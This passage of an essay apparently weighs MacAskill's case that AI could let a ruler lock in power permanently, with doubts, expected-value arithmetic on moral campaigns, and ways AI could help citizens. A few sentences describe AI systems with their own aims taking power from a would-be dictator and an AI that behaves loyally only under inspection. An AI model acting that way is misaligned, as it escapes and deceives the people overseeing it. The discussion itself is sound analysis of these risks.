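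The ruler would not need all of this at the start. A government that can secure itself for 10 years might use that time to develop the means of lasting another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks it fairly likely that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will have permanent effects of this kind, though he is not confident about any particular one.

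### Reasons for doubt

MacAskill cites the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot as evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves. They did try, but Pol Pot's purges helped bring him down by driving out officers such as Hun Sen and Heng Samrin, who fled across the border and later returned with the Vietnamese invasion. MacAskill would answer that a ruler with superhuman advisers would make fewer such mistakes. That may be true if the ruler listens to the advisers. Stalin dismissed many warnings that Germany was about to invade in June 1941.

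A more basic difficulty is that a would-be dictator has to trust his AI. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who tries such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power, because he would be relying on them to win and could not easily use human helpers to control them at the same time. This is a good reason for him to hesitate, but it should not reassure everyone else much, since an AI that escaped his control might treat them no better than he would have.

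Checking the working systems against a stored original may also be difficult. The original would have no information about events since it was stored, so somebody would have to explain the new situation to it and could influence its verdict in doing so. The scheme also depends on people learning to read an AI's aims from its internal workings much more reliably than they can now. Otherwise, a ruler could not tell a loyal system from one that only behaved loyally under inspection, which is the same problem secret police had with people.

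Rulers can also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect and give up power, but says this becomes less likely. A dictator never has to hear an opposing argument, and the people most likely to fight their way to that position are more likely than others to be cruel or narcissistic. With enough control over his own mind, a ruler might even choose to make his convictions unshakeable.

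The larger forecast rests on several uncertain assumptions, including that AGI arrives, that it speeds up technology enormously and that one group gets far ahead of its rivals. To the objection that history has always been in flux, MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling for good. The comparison explains how history could settle permanently after a long period of flux, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

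AI could also help citizens check their rulers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if skilled persuasion became cheap and widely available, it could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. Köbis and colleagues note that giving orders to machines may leave more evidence than giving them to people. Historians still argue over what Hitler said and when, but an investigator might be able to read exactly what an official asked a machine to do.

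AI might help reduce preference falsification. Suppose each of the ten villagers in the earlier example could privately tell a system whether he opposed the deportation, and the system reported only the total to all of them. The nine who were waiting for somebody else to speak would learn that everybody agreed with them. But they would have to trust whoever ran the system, and a government that ran it would have a list of every opponent in the village. Who benefits from the technology depends largely on who controls it when a crisis begins. Tools that several independent groups already own are harder for a new ruler to take away than tools that a single company or ministry provides.

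### Is it still worth changing attitudes now?

Some people spend money on widening the moral circle, for example by persuading the public to care about farm animals, foreigners or future generations. This spending might seem pointless if a small group may soon take control and ignore or reverse the public's views.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how far that reasoning goes. Suppose a campaign achieves some improvement in attitudes. There is a 20 percent chance that power becomes concentrated. If it does not, 60 percent of the gain survives in the long run, since attitudes also fade for ordinary reasons. If it does, only 10 percent survives. The expected survival is then

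0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 48% + 2% = 50%.

Without any risk of concentrated power, expected survival would be 60 percent. The risk therefore removes a sixth of the campaign's expected value, which should change a donor's decision only if another project was already nearly as good. Expected survival falls to 35 percent if the chance of concentrated power is 50 percent, and to 20 percent if the chance is 80 percent.

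The calculation treats all surviving gains as equally valuable, but a locked-in regime might preserve them for much longer. Suppose that whatever survives under concentrated power lasts ten times as long, and so is worth ten times as much. The second part of the sum then grows from 2 to 20, and the total from 50 to 68. Nearly a third of the campaign's value now comes from the unlikely case in which a dictator keeps a little of what it achieved. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's argument about permanence should therefore care a lot about that 10 percent.

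The effect of advanced AI depends on who takes power and what they already believe. A future ruler would probably come from a government, an army or an AI company, and would have grown up surrounded by other people's attitudes. If a campaign reached such people and raised survival under concentrated power from 10 to 40 percent, the original calculation would give 56 percent instead of 50. The values that developers write into AI systems may matter in the same way. MacAskill worries that a society able to design its successors will pass on its prevailing moral norms, including mistaken ones. On that view, it is unusually valuable to improve attitudes before then and to leave later generations free to disagree.

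Attitudes may also affect whether power becomes concentrated. A public that objects to rule by one man, and officials and engineers who refuse to help him, make a takeover harder while he still needs them. Lowering the chance of a takeover from 20 to 19 percent adds only half a percentage point to the survival of the campaign's original gain. Avoiding a dictatorship has a much greater benefit, but this calculation leaves out nearly all of it. General concern for animals or foreigners may do little to prevent a coup, though, so a donor who mainly wants to prevent one should compare such campaigns with more direct measures, such as checking military AI for hidden loyalties or ensuring that no single office controls all of it.
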